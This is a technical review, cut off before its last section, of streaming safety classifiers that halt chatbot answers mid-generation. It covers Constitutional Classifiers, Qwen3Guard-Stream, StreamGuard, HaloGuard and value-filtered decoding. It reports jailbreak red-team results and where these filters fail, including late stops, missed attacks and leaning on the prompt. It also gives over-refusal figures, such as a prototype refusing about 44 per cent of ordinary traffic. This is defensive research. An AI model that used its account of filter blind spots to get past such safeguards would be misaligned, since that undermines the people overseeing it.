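Sharma and colleagues tested two systems that differ in almost every respect, and the best-known results do not all belong to the same one.

| | Prototype | Improved system |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Classifiers fine-tuned from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model |
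| Main test | Paid human attackers | Automated attacks |
| Refusals of user traffic | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Added cost of computation | Not part of the headline result | 23.7% |

To test the prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably gets detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field. About 183 of them actively participated. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a report. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at roughly 4,700 hours, with a range of 3,200 to 7,400.

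None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even by a lenient standard that required only half the detail an unguarded model would give. By a stricter standard, which required similar detail, no report contained more than five answers. This is good evidence that the prototype was hard to defeat. But the test didn't penalise unnecessary refusals, and the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, so it was far from usable as a product.

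To compare the prototype's parts, Sharma and colleagues reran a random tenth of the attackers' prompts. Of these, 14 per cent succeeded against Claude with only its usual safety training. Adding the input classifier lowered the rate to 2 per cent, and adding the output classifier as well lowered it to 0.5 per cent.

Most of the measured reduction therefore came from a classifier that checks a complete request, which is easier than classifying an unfinished answer. The output classifier then blocked about three quarters of the remaining attacks. Each classifier's measured reduction depends on the order in which they were added, since the output classifier might have stopped many of the same attacks by itself. The starting figure of 14 per cent was also low, probably because many of the attackers' prompts had drifted from the original questions.

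The improved system had more examples of permitted content and new thresholds. On automated attacks that used methods absent from its training data, it cut the success rate from 86 per cent to less than 5 per cent. The prototype's test used different attacks, so its starting rate of 14 per cent is not comparable with the 86 per cent here. Nobody had spent thousands of hours looking for weaknesses in the improved system.

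The 0.38-point rise in refusals comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations with real users. False alarms were much more common in chemistry, the field that the filter covers. The rate was 1.5 per cent on chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and 26 per cent on those from GPQA, which experts wrote to be difficult for other scientists. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms at the same level of protection, so a poor grasp of advanced chemistry probably caused some of them.

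The output classifier, which is the prefix scorer, accounts for less than one percentage point of the 23.7 per cent increase in cost. In the traffic that Sharma and colleagues used for their estimate, the average input was 19,323 tokens long, because it can include earlier conversation and documents, and the average output was 607. Both classifiers came from the same model, so the output classifier's share of the increase was about the same as its share of the tokens they processed, which was 3 per cent.

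### Stopping in time

Most automated tests of the improved system evaluated complete answers. A filter can pass such a test and still fail in use if it detects harmful content only after the user has read it. Sharma and colleagues checked for this with 10,000 attacks, of which the system blocked 96.7 per cent. When the output classifier had blocked an attack, they cut the answer at the token where the classifier's score first crossed the threshold and had a language model judge whether the visible part was already harmful.

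The system stopped 117 attacks too late, or 1.17 per cent of all attempts. It never blocked another 3.3 per cent, for a combined 4.5 per cent.

The 1.17 per cent rate of late stops looks low partly because it is a share of all attempts, including those blocked by the input classifier, which acts before the answer begins and so can't stop it too late. For judging prefix scoring, the share of the output classifier's own stops that came too late matters more. If the input classifier blocked, say, 9,000 of the attacks and the output classifier blocked the other 670, that share was 17 per cent. If the output classifier blocked most of the attacks, it was close to 1 per cent.

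A language model also classified the cut-off answers as harmful or harmless by comparing them with an unguarded model's answer to the same question. The result depends on how much detail counts as harmful, and a reader with some training may be able to use a fragment that was rated too vague to be harmful.

### What the 2026 successor kept and changed

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) described a new version, also from Anthropic. The old output classifier read answers without the requests, which was a weakness because some answers look harmless until one knows the question. An exchange classifier replaced it. This classifier reads the request first, then reads the request and the answer together as the answer grows.

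The exchange classifier was the old input classifier, applied to unfinished answers without any training designed for that role. It did better than the earlier pair of classifiers. This seems to contradict the argument that a model must be trained on fragments to judge them, but the exchange classifier may have done better because it also saw the request and was larger than the old output classifier.

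Running it on all traffic took a lot of computation, so Cunningham and colleagues added a scorer that runs before it and needs much less. This scorer is a linear probe, a single layer that reads the numbers the chatbot computes while writing. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, they estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. But the probe has to run inside the chatbot, so it can't simply be moved to another model, as a classifier that reads only text can.

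The probe's training keeps one label for the whole exchange and applies it to every prefix, as in the 2025 system. It differs in how it scores each position and how much that position counts. First, the probe's raw score is averaged over the last 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't trigger an alarm. The loss is then a weighted sum:

loss = Σ wₖ × BCE(y, σ(zₖ)), where wₖ is proportional to e^(zₖ/τ)

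Here zₖ is the averaged raw score at token k, σ converts it into a probability, and τ, set to 1, controls how unequal the weights are. If the averaged score is −4 at fifty positions and +4 at one, that one position carries about 98 per cent of the weight.

The weighting is meant for texts that share a beginning. If two answers have the same harmless opening and one later becomes harmful, equal weights make the loss lowest when the scorer gives the opening a 0.5 probability of harm. Cunningham and colleagues regard that as a mistake, because the opening is harmless. With their weights, a low score from the probe on the opening adds almost nothing to the loss, even in the answer that becomes harmful. A confident alarm in a harmless answer still adds a lot.

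For FUDGE, 0.5 would have been the right forecast. The successor uses the same labels as FUDGE but trains its probe to recognise the part of a text that makes it harmful, rather than to forecast. The running maximum had already moved the 2025 classifier towards this kind of recognition, and the new weights do so more smoothly. As τ approaches zero, the probe learns only from the highest-scoring position, while at τ = 1 it can learn from several.

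Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded attack conversations. It let through the fewest attacks when it used both the averaging and the weights, and did worse when they trained it with the running maximum, including the gradual version from 2025. They tested this only on the probe, so the result doesn't show that the running maximum was a poor choice for the original classifier, which was a whole language model. They also counted an attack as blocked if the alarm came at any point in the answer, so the comparison doesn't account for how late the alarm came.

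In the final system, the probe screens every conversation and passes about 5.5 per cent of them to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores. Human attackers tested each version. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of eight forbidden questions, it gets answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Cost relative to the old system | User traffic refused |
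|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The new system clearly needs much less computation, but the gain in security is less certain. At the old system's rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. The questions and rewards also changed between the tests.

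Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent reported in 2025. Their rebuilt version of the older design had a rate of 0.073 per cent, so most of the improvement did not come from the new architecture.

### Did halting filters descend from steering?

Sharma and colleagues' paper doesn't cite FUDGE, GeDi, Controlled Decoding, PPLM, DExperts, RAD or DIRECTOR. It contains no sign that they built on FUDGE, although the similarity between the losses suggests they did. The related work it discusses consists of moderation classifiers such as Meta's Llama Guard, training against known attacks, and methods that read or change a model's internal state. It gives a source for the next-token term in the loss, but presents the prefix term as a direct answer to the need to score text as it appears. Cunningham and colleagues don't cite FUDGE, GeDi or Controlled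 Decoding either.

One early paper on filters, *ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025), does cite steering research. It mentions NADO, Meng and colleagues' successor to FUDGE, and RIPA, a method for steering text away from invented facts. ShieldHead attaches a small safety classifier to a chatbot's last layer, next to the layer that predicts tokens. The classifier scores each token in 0.4 milliseconds, while an 8-billion-parameter chatbot takes 48 milliseconds to write one.

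To test their classifier, Xuan and colleagues had people label individual tokens, with everything after the first unsafe token marked as unsafe. They cite NADO and RIPA only as precedents for labels that take the earlier text into account. They credit the idea of the classifier itself to the practice of turning a language model into a reward model by replacing its output layer, and the way they clean up token labels during training to a 2022 method for learning from ambiguous labels.

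ShieldHead's design is closest to that of DIRECTOR, which had already placed a safety layer beside the token layer in 2022. ShieldHead cites neither DIRECTOR nor Constitutional Classifiers, which had appeared six months earlier. Xuan and colleagues started from the same simple solution, giving each token the label of its whole text, and then refined those labels. They could have reached that solution without FUDGE, because it is the obvious first thing to try when labels exist only for complete texts.

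Most of the documented influences on the later filters are other filters. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* credits 2025 work by Zhang and others for its way of finding the first unsafe token. Kavumba and colleagues call Constitutional Classifiers "conceptually close" to their own filter, since both learn from partial answers to anticipate harm. Kavumba and colleagues' training target is a value function in the sense used by Mudgal and colleagues, but they do not cite FUDGE. Lenin and colleagues describe their filter as closest to Qwen3Guard's streaming version in form and to Constitutional Classifiers in its approach to data.

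Researchers at Anthropic may have read FUDGE without citing it, since papers on jailbreaks tend to cite other papers on jailbreaks. They may also have picked up the idea without knowing its source. But a claim that the safety filters descend from earlier prefix scorers needs positive evidence, and the only direct link so far is ShieldHead's remark about labelling its test data.

A shared background explains the resemblance better. Reinforcement learning had long used networks that predict the final reward from an unfinished game or task. Di He and colleagues based their 2017 value network for translation on AlphaGo's, and Mudgal and colleagues derived Controlled Decoding from reinforcement learning theory. The term "value head" also comes from reinforcement learning, and chatbot developers were already training reward models for other purposes. Steering researchers and filter developers could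 both have drawn on these methods without reading each other's work.

Safety filters and controlled text generation may still be combined. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that future research could feed the classifier's signals directly into the chatbot's choice of words, as GeDi and FUDGE had done with much smaller models five years earlier.

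## 2025 and 2026: how streaming filters label an unfinished answer

Constitutional Classifiers gave every prefix of a training answer the label of the complete answer. Developers of other streaming filters have tried labels that can change partway through an answer. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) label individual words. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes boundary labels, which mark where an answer first becomes unsafe. Kavumba and colleagues use forecast labels, which give the average harmfulness of several continuations from the same prefix.

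Li and colleagues discuss an answer that opens by calling poaching illegal and damaging to local communities. It goes on, "However, for those who are determined to pursue this criminal activity", and then offers a step-by-step guide. The table shows roughly how each method would label this answer, with invented numbers for the forecast.

| Training target | The warning | "However, for those who are determined …" | The guide |
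|---|---|---|---|
| Final label | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Word labels | Harmless | Nouns, verbs and adjectives probably harmful | Nouns, verbs and adjectives harmful |
| Boundary label | Safe | Safe until the harm appears | Unsafe |
| Forecast label | 0.3 | 0.8 | Close to 1 |

### Labelling harmful words

Li and colleagues trained their filter, the Streaming Content Monitor, on FineHarm, their collection of about 29,000 prompts with answers. To find the harmful words, they first compared how probable each token was under an uncensored and a safety-trained version of the same model, much as DExperts compares its anti-expert and expert. They also asked a capable language model to pick the words out. Neither method gave labels they considered reasonable, so they instead had a language model label each sentence and a program mark the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful.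 Function words such as "of" always count as harmless.

The rule is crude, since it would mark "Tuesday" as harmful in a harmful sentence about buying chemicals on a Tuesday. But it never marks "The" as harmful, and it leaves about two thirds of the words in harmful answers unmarked.

During training, the filter has two scorers. A token scorer rates each token given the prompt and the text so far, and a holistic scorer rates the whole answer once it is complete. The loss has a term for each, plus a term that ties them together:

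loss = α × token loss + (1 − α) × whole-answer loss − β × log(1 − h + h × m)

Here h is the holistic score, m is the highest token score in the answer, and α and β are weights. When h is 0.9, the last term adds 1.27β to the loss if m is 0.2, but only 0.09β if m is 0.9. The filter therefore learns to find at least one harmful token in any answer that it rates as harmful overall. In the opposite case, with h at 0.1 and m at 0.9, the term adds only 0.01β, so the filter has to learn from the token labels not to flag tokens in harmless answers.

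Li and colleagues remove the holistic scorer after training because it needs the complete answer. They hope that training with it helps the token scorer anticipate some of what follows. The word labels don't require predicting the rest of the answer, since the warning about poaching counts as harmless however the answer ends.

In use, the filter stops an answer once it has flagged k tokens as harmful. Raising k from 1 to 10 increased the share of stopped answers that were harmful from about 84 to 98 per cent, but reduced the share of harmful answers it caught from about 99 to 91 per cent. The count never goes down during an answer, so long harmless answers are more likely to be stopped than short ones. If the filter wrongly flagged one harmless token in 1,000 and its errors were independent, a k of 5 would stop 0.4 per cent of harmless answers with 1,000 tokens and 56 per cent of those with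 5,000.

For comparison, Li and colleagues trained a classifier only on complete answers and then ran it on every prefix, as ARGS had done with a reward model. The 7-billion-parameter version caught 98.4 per cent of harmful answers but also stopped 36.8 per cent of harmless ones. The Streaming Content Monitor, built on the same language model, caught 97.2 per cent and stopped 2.3 per cent. Both checked every token, so the difference can't come from the number of checks.

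On average, the monitor needed only the first 18 per cent of an answer's tokens. This figure measures position in the answer, not the delay after the first harmful word. Harmful answers in FineHarm average about 21 sentences, 46 per cent of them harmful, and the harmful words are spread fairly evenly. If the harmful sentences fell at random, at least one of the first three sentences would be harmful 84 per cent of the time. Since 18 per cent of 21 sentences is almost four, the monitor may often stop an answer after the harm has begun.

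### Finding the first unsafe token

To find where an unsafe training answer turns unsafe, the Qwen3Guard-Stream developers cut it after each token and had several language models continue it from there. Another version of Qwen3Guard, which reads whole answers, rated the results. If it rated at least 85 per cent of them unsafe or controversial, a large language model then judged the prefix alone, with instructions not to guess what came next. The boundary is the first token at which the prefix fails both checks. Every token before it counts as safe, and that token and all later ones take the label of the whole answer.

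Suppose 14 of 16 continuations (87.5 per cent) of "To build a bomb, first you must" are harmful, so the prefix fails the rollout check. But a judge who reads only the prefix finds nothing unsafe in it, and the prefix is labelled "safe". The developers added the judge because language models may continue a text harmfully even when the latest token is innocent. The judge therefore overrules the rollout check's forecast wherever harm is predictable but not yet present.

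Qwen3Guard-Stream flags an answer only after two alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent and affected 1 per cent of tokens, a filter that acted on the first alarm would stop 63 per cent of harmless 100-token answers, and this rule would reduce that to about 1 per cent. The real benefit is smaller, because neighbouring prefixes differ by only one token, so a filter that misjudges one will often misjudge the next.

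Tests in *SentGuard* suggest that training on prefixes reduces false alarms. When the 8-billion-parameter versions of the streaming filter and the whole-answer classifier were run on growing prefixes from five benchmarks, the streaming filter flagged fewer safe answers on all five. The gap was widest on StreamSafe, which includes the chatbot's reasoning before its answer. There, the streaming filter flagged 12.6 per cent of safe answers and the whole-answer classifier flagged 45.4 per cent. The whole-answer classifier also caught more harm in the first sentence, so some of the gap reflects its greater tendency to flag text, whether safe or harmful.

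To test the filter's timing, the Qwen team asked people to mark the first unsafe sentence in each answer, since annotators rarely agree on a token. The team dropped answers on which the annotators disagreed, leaving 813. The filter's first alarm fell inside the marked sentence in almost 86 per cent of them. Dropping the disputed cases probably made the test easier. In a harder set that included the model's reasoning, the filter detected the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in 66.8 per cent of cases.

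The team also used the filter to repair answers. When the filter fires, a program called CARE goes back to an earlier point and steers the base model towards a safer answer, making up to five attempts. CARE raised the share of a small Qwen chatbot's answers that a larger Qwen model judged safe from 47.5 to 85.7 per cent, and quality ratings also rose. Users waited for about 70 extra tokens on average. The filter decides when to steer, as did the detector that served as the gate in Kim and Cho's detoxification system.

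### Forecast labels

Kavumba and colleagues' filter, StreamGuard, also learns from rollouts, but it keeps their average. Four language models each continue a prefix four times, a classifier rates the 16 completed answers between 0 and 1, and the label is

label = (rating₁ + rating₂ + … + rating₁₆) / 16

If 12 continuations are fully harmful and 4 are harmless, the label is 0.75. At the last token of a training answer, the label is the answer's true label. These labels estimate a value function for harm instead of reward, under a mixture of four models instead of a single base model.

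StreamGuard runs no rollouts when deployed. Its 8-billion-parameter version produces a score in 9.5 milliseconds, slightly less than the 9.8 milliseconds a chatbot of the same size takes to write a token.

Kavumba and colleagues object that final labels mark openings such as "The" as unsafe. This is true of single examples, but a classifier learns from all the examples together. If 60 per cent of the training answers that begin with "The" are harmful, a well-fitted classifier gives "The" a score of 0.6, as FUDGE's classifier would.

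Final labels are noisier than forecast labels, though the noise does not bias the scores. When harmful and harmless endings are equally likely, a final label is always off by 0.5, while the average of 16 independent rollouts is typically off by about 0.125. A classifier trained on final labels therefore needs more examples.

The mix of training answers is a more serious problem. Suppose that half the training answers are harmful, and that among those with a certain opening the share is 60 per cent. The opening is then 1.5 times as common in harmful answers as in harmless ones. If only one answer in 1,000 is harmful when the filter is in use, the odds of harm after this opening are

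1.5 × (1 / 999) ≈ 0.0015

which is a chance of 0.15 per cent. A filter that reports 60 per cent is right about its training set and wrong by a factor of 400 about the chatbot it monitors. With a threshold of 0.5, it would stop every answer with this opening, and almost all of them would have been harmless. A developer who knows both rates can correct the score with the same formula, provided that harmful and harmless answers in use each resemble those in training. Nobody has to relabel a prefix.

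Forecast labels also depend on a mix, in their case the mix of models that write the continuations. Kavumba and colleagues didn't train their filter on final labels for comparison, so their experiments don't test the objection.

### StreamGuard against Qwen3Guard

The table compares the 8-billion-parameter versions of StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream on the 813 unsafe answers that the Qwen team annotated. An alarm counts as on time if it comes before the end of the sentence the team marked. The table also lists their false alarms on a separate set of harmless answers that sound risky.

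| | Qwen3Guard-Stream | StreamGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped on time | 89.9% | 92.6% |
| Stopped late | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Missed | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| Harmless answers stopped | 4.6% | 4.5% |

StreamGuard missed about 40 harmful answers and Qwen3Guard-Stream about 64. The share of late stops did not fall, so the gain in timely stops came entirely from answers that Qwen3Guard-Stream never flagged. The figures don't show that forecasting detects harm sooner.

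It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the labels, because StreamGuard is based on Llama 3 and Qwen3Guard-Stream on Qwen3, and they were trained on different data. The whole-answer version of Qwen3Guard rated StreamGuard's rollouts, so StreamGuard was trained partly on the ratings of a model from the same family as its competitor. In the middle size class, StreamGuard again stopped more answers on time (92.4 per cent against 91.0), but it also stopped more harmless ones (6.0 per cent against 4.9).

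Kavumba and colleagues' experiments with their own labels are easier to interpret because the filter's architecture stayed the same. The experiments varied which models write the continuations and how the program combines the continuations' ratings.

| How the labels were made | Stopped on time | Missed | Harmless answers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, four models | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Highest rating, four models | 95.1% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
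| Lowest rating, four models | 82.5% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| Average, Llama 3 8B only | 93.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Average, Qwen2.5 7B only | 85.9% | 7.8% | 4.4% |

Taking the highest rating trains the filter to predict whether a harmful ending is possible, more than how likely it is. If a prefix leads to harm 5 per cent of the time, at least one of 16 independent continuations will be harmful 56 per cent of the time, and the label will then be close to 1. The filter catches more harm as a result, but it also stops about 50 per cent more harmless answers.

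The choice of models affected timing even more than the switch from average to highest rating. The filter stopped 93.8 per cent of the answers on time with Llama's continuations and 85.9 per cent with Qwen's. Perhaps Qwen refuses more often partway through, which would lower the labels. An average over several models may also fit none of them. If one model would finish a text harmfully 60 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, an equal mixture of the two gives 40 per cent, which is wrong for both. A filter for one particular chatbot should ideally be trained on that chatbot's own continuations.

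Kavumba and colleagues also argue that forecast labels are easier to reuse than boundaries, because a label is attached to a piece of text, while a boundary is a token number that can't be used with a model that splits words differently. They used labels made for Llama to train a Gemma filter with 1 billion parameters, which missed only 3.5 per cent of the 813 answers. But a developer can also store a boundary as a character position, as Lenin and colleagues do for HaloGuard 2.0, so ease of reuse is little reason to prefer forecasts.

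Wang and colleagues use a forecast to check whether a flagged answer is unsafe. Their filter is a modified version of the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream. When it flags a token, the same network, with an added module, summarises how the answer will probably continue, reasons about the summary and gives a second verdict. The program stops the answer only if both verdicts are "unsafe". On four sets of sensitive but harmless material, the second verdict cut the rate of wrongful blocking from 28.7 to 7.2 per cent. The success rate of jailbreaks rose from 12.0 to 12.5 per cent.

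This is a large improvement for a filter that is given no more of the answer than before. Some of the gain may come from the written reasoning rather than the predicted ending. A bigger network also helps, since the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream wrongly blocked 11.4 per cent without writing anything out. The check takes time, and the base model keeps writing until it finishes.

### When the harm starts with the first word

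In the timing test on the 813 answers, the marked sentence was the first one 91 per cent of the time. Since every answer in the test is unsafe, a filter that stopped them all immediately would get a perfect score. Only about 73 answers turn unsafe later, so the overall percentages barely reflect how either filter handles those.

Other collections have the same bias. According to the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), most unsafe answers turn harmful near the start. Lenin and colleagues found that 97.8 per cent of the 144,721 unsafe answers in the first part of HaloGuard's training data were harmful from the first token. Boundary labels and final labels are identical for those answers, because both mark every token as unsafe. A filter can then get most of its labels right by judging the prompt and ignoring the answer.

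In FineHarm, a filter that stopped every answer to a harmful prompt, and no others, would catch 98.8 per cent of the harmful answers and wrongly stop 37.5 per cent of the harmless ones. The 7-billion-parameter classifier that Li and colleagues trained on complete answers had almost the same rates on prefixes, 98.4 and 36.8 per cent. The similarity may be a coincidence, but we would expect it if the classifier reacted to the request, or to opening words that repeat it. The Streaming Content Monitor stopped so few harmless answers that it must rely to a large extent on the answer itself.

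The prompt is still useful evidence of whether an interaction is harmful. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports tests on a collection of interactions, each consisting of a prompt and its answer, of which 3.6 per cent are harmful. When classifiers trained on this collection used the prompt alone, 46 to 49 per cent of the interactions they blocked were harmful. That is about 13 times the rate for blocking at random, but more than half of the blocked interactions were safe.

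Qwen3Guard-Stream doesn't seem to depend on the prompt alone either. On StreamSafe, which includes cases where the harm emerges gradually, it flagged 25.7 per cent of unsafe answers by the end of the first sentence, 36.9 per cent by the second, 76.2 per cent by the fourth and 90.9 per cent by the sixth. If it had judged only the prompt, nearly all its alarms would have come in the first sentence.

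Developers have handled the bias in different ways. The SingProbe team built a benchmark in which some unsafe answers begin with a long safe passage, to test whether background information or disclaimers delay the alarm. *Kelp* (2025) describes a filter trained only on whole-answer labels. Its loss pushes predictions for the first few tokens towards "harmless" and those for the last few towards the true label, and discourages drops in predicted harm in between. The push towards "harmless" should prevent an alarm based on the prompt alone, but it also teaches the filter the wrong label for the opening of the many answers that are harmful from the first word.

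### HaloGuard's matched pairs

Lenin and colleagues tested directly whether filters rely on the prompt rather than the answer. They generated 332 pairs of answers, with both answers in a pair responding to the same prompt. One answer turns harmful partway through, and the other stays safe. A filter handles a pair correctly if it flags the harmful answer and not the safe one, so judging the prompt doesn't help.

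The base filter, trained only on the first part of the data, handled 13.9 per cent of the pairs correctly. It fired on both answers in 45.8 per cent of pairs and on neither in 40.4 per cent. On the harmful answers, its median first alarm came 40 tokens before the harm. The results on the safe twins show that the filter mostly could not tell which answers would turn harmful, although its early alarms would look like foresight in an ordinary timing test.

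The base filter did react to the answers, though too weakly to separate most pairs. In the 46 pairs it separated, it fired only on the unsafe twin. A filter that used only the prompt could not have separated any pair, and if the 46 had been luck, about half would have been backwards. Lenin and colleagues instead take the lack of backwards pairs as a sign that the filter was deciding from the prompt, because they expect a filter that read the answers to get some pairs backwards.

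To correct this, Lenin and colleagues built a second training set of 106,043 answers, modelled on the base filter's mistakes. Each safe answer has an unsafe counterpart with the same prompt and similar wording and length. About half of the unsafe answers begin with a safe passage, such as a caveat or a refusal. A language model generates the safe passage and the harmful continuation separately, so the boundary is known exactly without rollouts. During training, tokens within 16 positions of the boundary count three times as much as the others.

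In their first attempt, Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding unsafe twins. This halved the false alarm rate, but the share of harmful answers the filter caught also fell by 17 percentage points, apparently because it treated whole topics as safe. In their second attempt, they added twins, but different language models wrote the two answers in each pair. The share of pairs the filter handled correctly rose from 13.9 to 88 per cent, yet its average F1 on six public benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful answers caught, on a scale up to 100.) The filter had probably learned in part to recognise which model wrote an answer. In the final set, the same model writes both twins.

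Further training on the second set made the filter worse on the benchmarks, because no single threshold on its scores separated safe from unsafe answers as well as before. Lenin and colleagues therefore averaged the parameters of the base filter and the retrained one. The released filter has 0.8 billion parameters and stops an answer if one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. The higher threshold lets it stop a one-token answer, which a filter that waits for several harmful tokens can't do.

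Average F1 on the six benchmarks rose from 72.8 for the base filter to 83.6, and false alarms fell from 1,465 to 912. The best version of Qwen3Guard-Stream scored 81.0. This comparison favours HaloGuard, because Lenin and colleagues had used its errors on these same benchmarks to design the second training set, though they excluded the benchmark answers and near copies of them from that set. They also chose the thresholds on the benchmarks, but that mattered little, since F1 was still 83.3 when they chose them on one half of each benchmark and tested on the other.

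The benchmarks also contain errors. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent mistakes by an intermediate version and attributed 19.4 per cent to wrong benchmark labels and 18.1 per cent to differences in policy, with some overlap. Although they judged by their own rules, small differences between filters on these benchmarks, such as StreamGuard's lead of 1.5 points over Qwen3Guard-Stream in average F1, deserve little weight.

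Averaging the parameters also undid some of the correction. In an earlier round, the retrained filter alone scored 72.6 per cent on onset recall, which measures how well a filter catches harm that begins partway through an answer, while the equal average scored 47.6 per cent. The average did better on the benchmarks, with an F1 of 81.0 against 76.3 for the retrained filter. Lenin and colleagues released the equal average, but suggest giving the retrained filter more weight if stopping harm early matters more.

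## 2026: thresholds on predicted safety and the rate of false alarms

A halting filter checks an answer at every token, so it has many chances to stop a harmless one. If it fires by mistake on 1 token in 10,000 and the errors are independent, it stops 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 9.5 per cent, of harmless 1,000-token answers. To stop only one such answer in 1,000, it could make no more than one error per million tokens.

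Neighbouring prefixes are nearly identical, so real errors are not independent and false alarms come in runs. With the same error rate of 1 in 10,000 tokens, the filter would stop 10 per cent of harmless answers if each affected answer contained one error, but 0.01 per cent if every token in the affected answers were an error. The error rate per token is therefore a poor guide to how many answers a filter will wrongly stop.

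Developers have mostly used rules of thumb to limit false alarms. In HaloGuard, for example, Lenin and colleagues combined two thresholds because a single threshold fires on isolated spikes in the score. Such rules may work well, but they do not guarantee any limit on the share of harmless answers they will stop.

### Calibration at each token is not enough

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) point out in *E-valuator* that well-calibrated scores do not solve the problem. The paper is about AI agents, which a scorer rates after each action, but the argument applies equally to tokens.

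Suppose half of all answers end safely, and a scorer rates the chance of a safe ending as either 0.9 or 0.1. At every token, it gives 0.9 to nine in ten of the answers that will end safely and to one in ten of the others. These scores are perfectly calibrated, because 90 per cent of the prefixes that score 0.9 lead to safe endings. But if the scorer errs independently at each token, 99.5 per cent of the safe answers will score 0.1 at least once in the first 50 tokens.

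This scorer doesn't take its earlier readings into account. After ten high readings, a single low one should hardly change the estimate. A true value function doesn't have this fault, because it gives the probability of a safe ending given the whole prefix.

The true value is also a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value. NADO and Controlled Decoding used this averaging identity in training. In the three-token example, the values after A, B and C average to 0.53, the value before the token is chosen. The value can still fall sharply at a particular token.

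### Removing tokens below a threshold

Einbinder and colleagues build a steering method on this property, which they call value-filtered decoding. It removes every token that would take the predicted chance of a safe ending below a threshold c, and rescales the rest:

P(next token) = P_base(next token) / Z if V(prefix + next token) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

Z is the total base probability of the tokens that remain. With c = 0.5, the example works out as follows.

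| Token | Base probability | Value | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The chance of a safe ending rises from 0.53 to 0.86. B is still one and a half times as likely as C, as it was in the base model, whereas FUDGE and the exponential rule of Controlled Decoding both shifted the balance further towards B. With c = 0.1, the filter would remove nothing and leave the base model's probabilities unchanged. Einbinder and colleagues want to limit changes in this way because any change to a safe answer may make it less helpful or fluent. They prove that their filter has the smallest KL divergence from the base model of any method that avoids tokens below c.

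To avoid scoring the whole vocabulary, the program draws one token from the base model and keeps it if its score is at least c. Otherwise it draws 39 more and takes the first that passes, or the highest-scoring one if none does. If the values are exact and the prefix's value is at least c, some token in the vocabulary always passes, because the possible next values average to the prefix's value and so can't all be lower.

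### A limit that does not depend on length

How often will the filter interfere with an answer that would have been safe anyway? Take a prompt to which the base model gives a safe answer with probability p. Einbinder and colleagues prove that, among the safe answers, the share whose value ever falls below c is at most

c / (1 − c) × (1 − p) / p

The proof uses only answers that end safely. Among these, the value V tends to rise, so it is no longer a martingale, but the odds of harm, (1 − V) / V, are a martingale. In the example, the odds start at 0.47 / 0.53 = 0.89. Answers that end safely continue with A, B and C in 19, 51 and 30 per cent of cases, and the odds then become 4, 0.11 and 0.25 respectively. Their weighted average is still 0.89.

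In 1939, the mathematician Jean Ville published a limit on the chance that such a quantity ever reaches a given level. A gambler who starts a fair game with £1 and can't borrow has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever holding £100. If the chance were higher, stopping at £100 would leave the gambler with more than £1 on average, and the game wouldn't be fair. The odds of harm start at (1 − p) / p, and the value is below c exactly when the odds exceed (1 − c) / c. Dividing the first expression by the second gives the limit.

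Counting answers gives the same limit. If the threshold c is 0.1, fewer than one in ten of the answers that drop below it will end safely, so the filter catches at least nine harmful answers for every safe one. If 990 of 1,000 answers are safe, 10 are harmful, so the filter can catch at most about 1.1 safe ones, or 0.11 per cent of the 990. If 500 are safe, the limit is about 56, or 11 per cent.

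| Threshold c | Prompt with 99% safe answers | 90% safe | 50% safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 1.2% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 11% | 100% |

The formula doesn't include the length of the answer, so the limit is the same for 20 tokens as for 20,000, although the program makes a thousand times as many checks on the longer answer.

For a mix of prompts, the limit on the rate of false alarms is an average over the safe answers. Suppose 99 in 100 safe answers come from prompts that the base model answers safely 99.9 per cent of the time, and the remaining one comes from a prompt that it answers safely only 10 per cent of the time. With c = 0.1, the overall limit is 1.01 per cent, and the risky prompt accounts for almost all of it. The average rate of false alarms can therefore be low even if the rate is very high for people who ask about dangerous subjects for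 good reasons.

The odds of harm, divided by their starting value, also equal the probability of the text so far among harmful answers divided by its probability among safe ones, a ratio that GeDi was designed to estimate in 2020. If GeDi's small model had written the text with the non-toxic label, the chance of the text ever becoming 100 times as probable under the toxic label as under the non-toxic one would be at most 1 per cent, however long the text. This limit does not hold for GeDi as used, because it divides the score by the length of the text and because a different model writes the text.

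### The same limit for a halting filter

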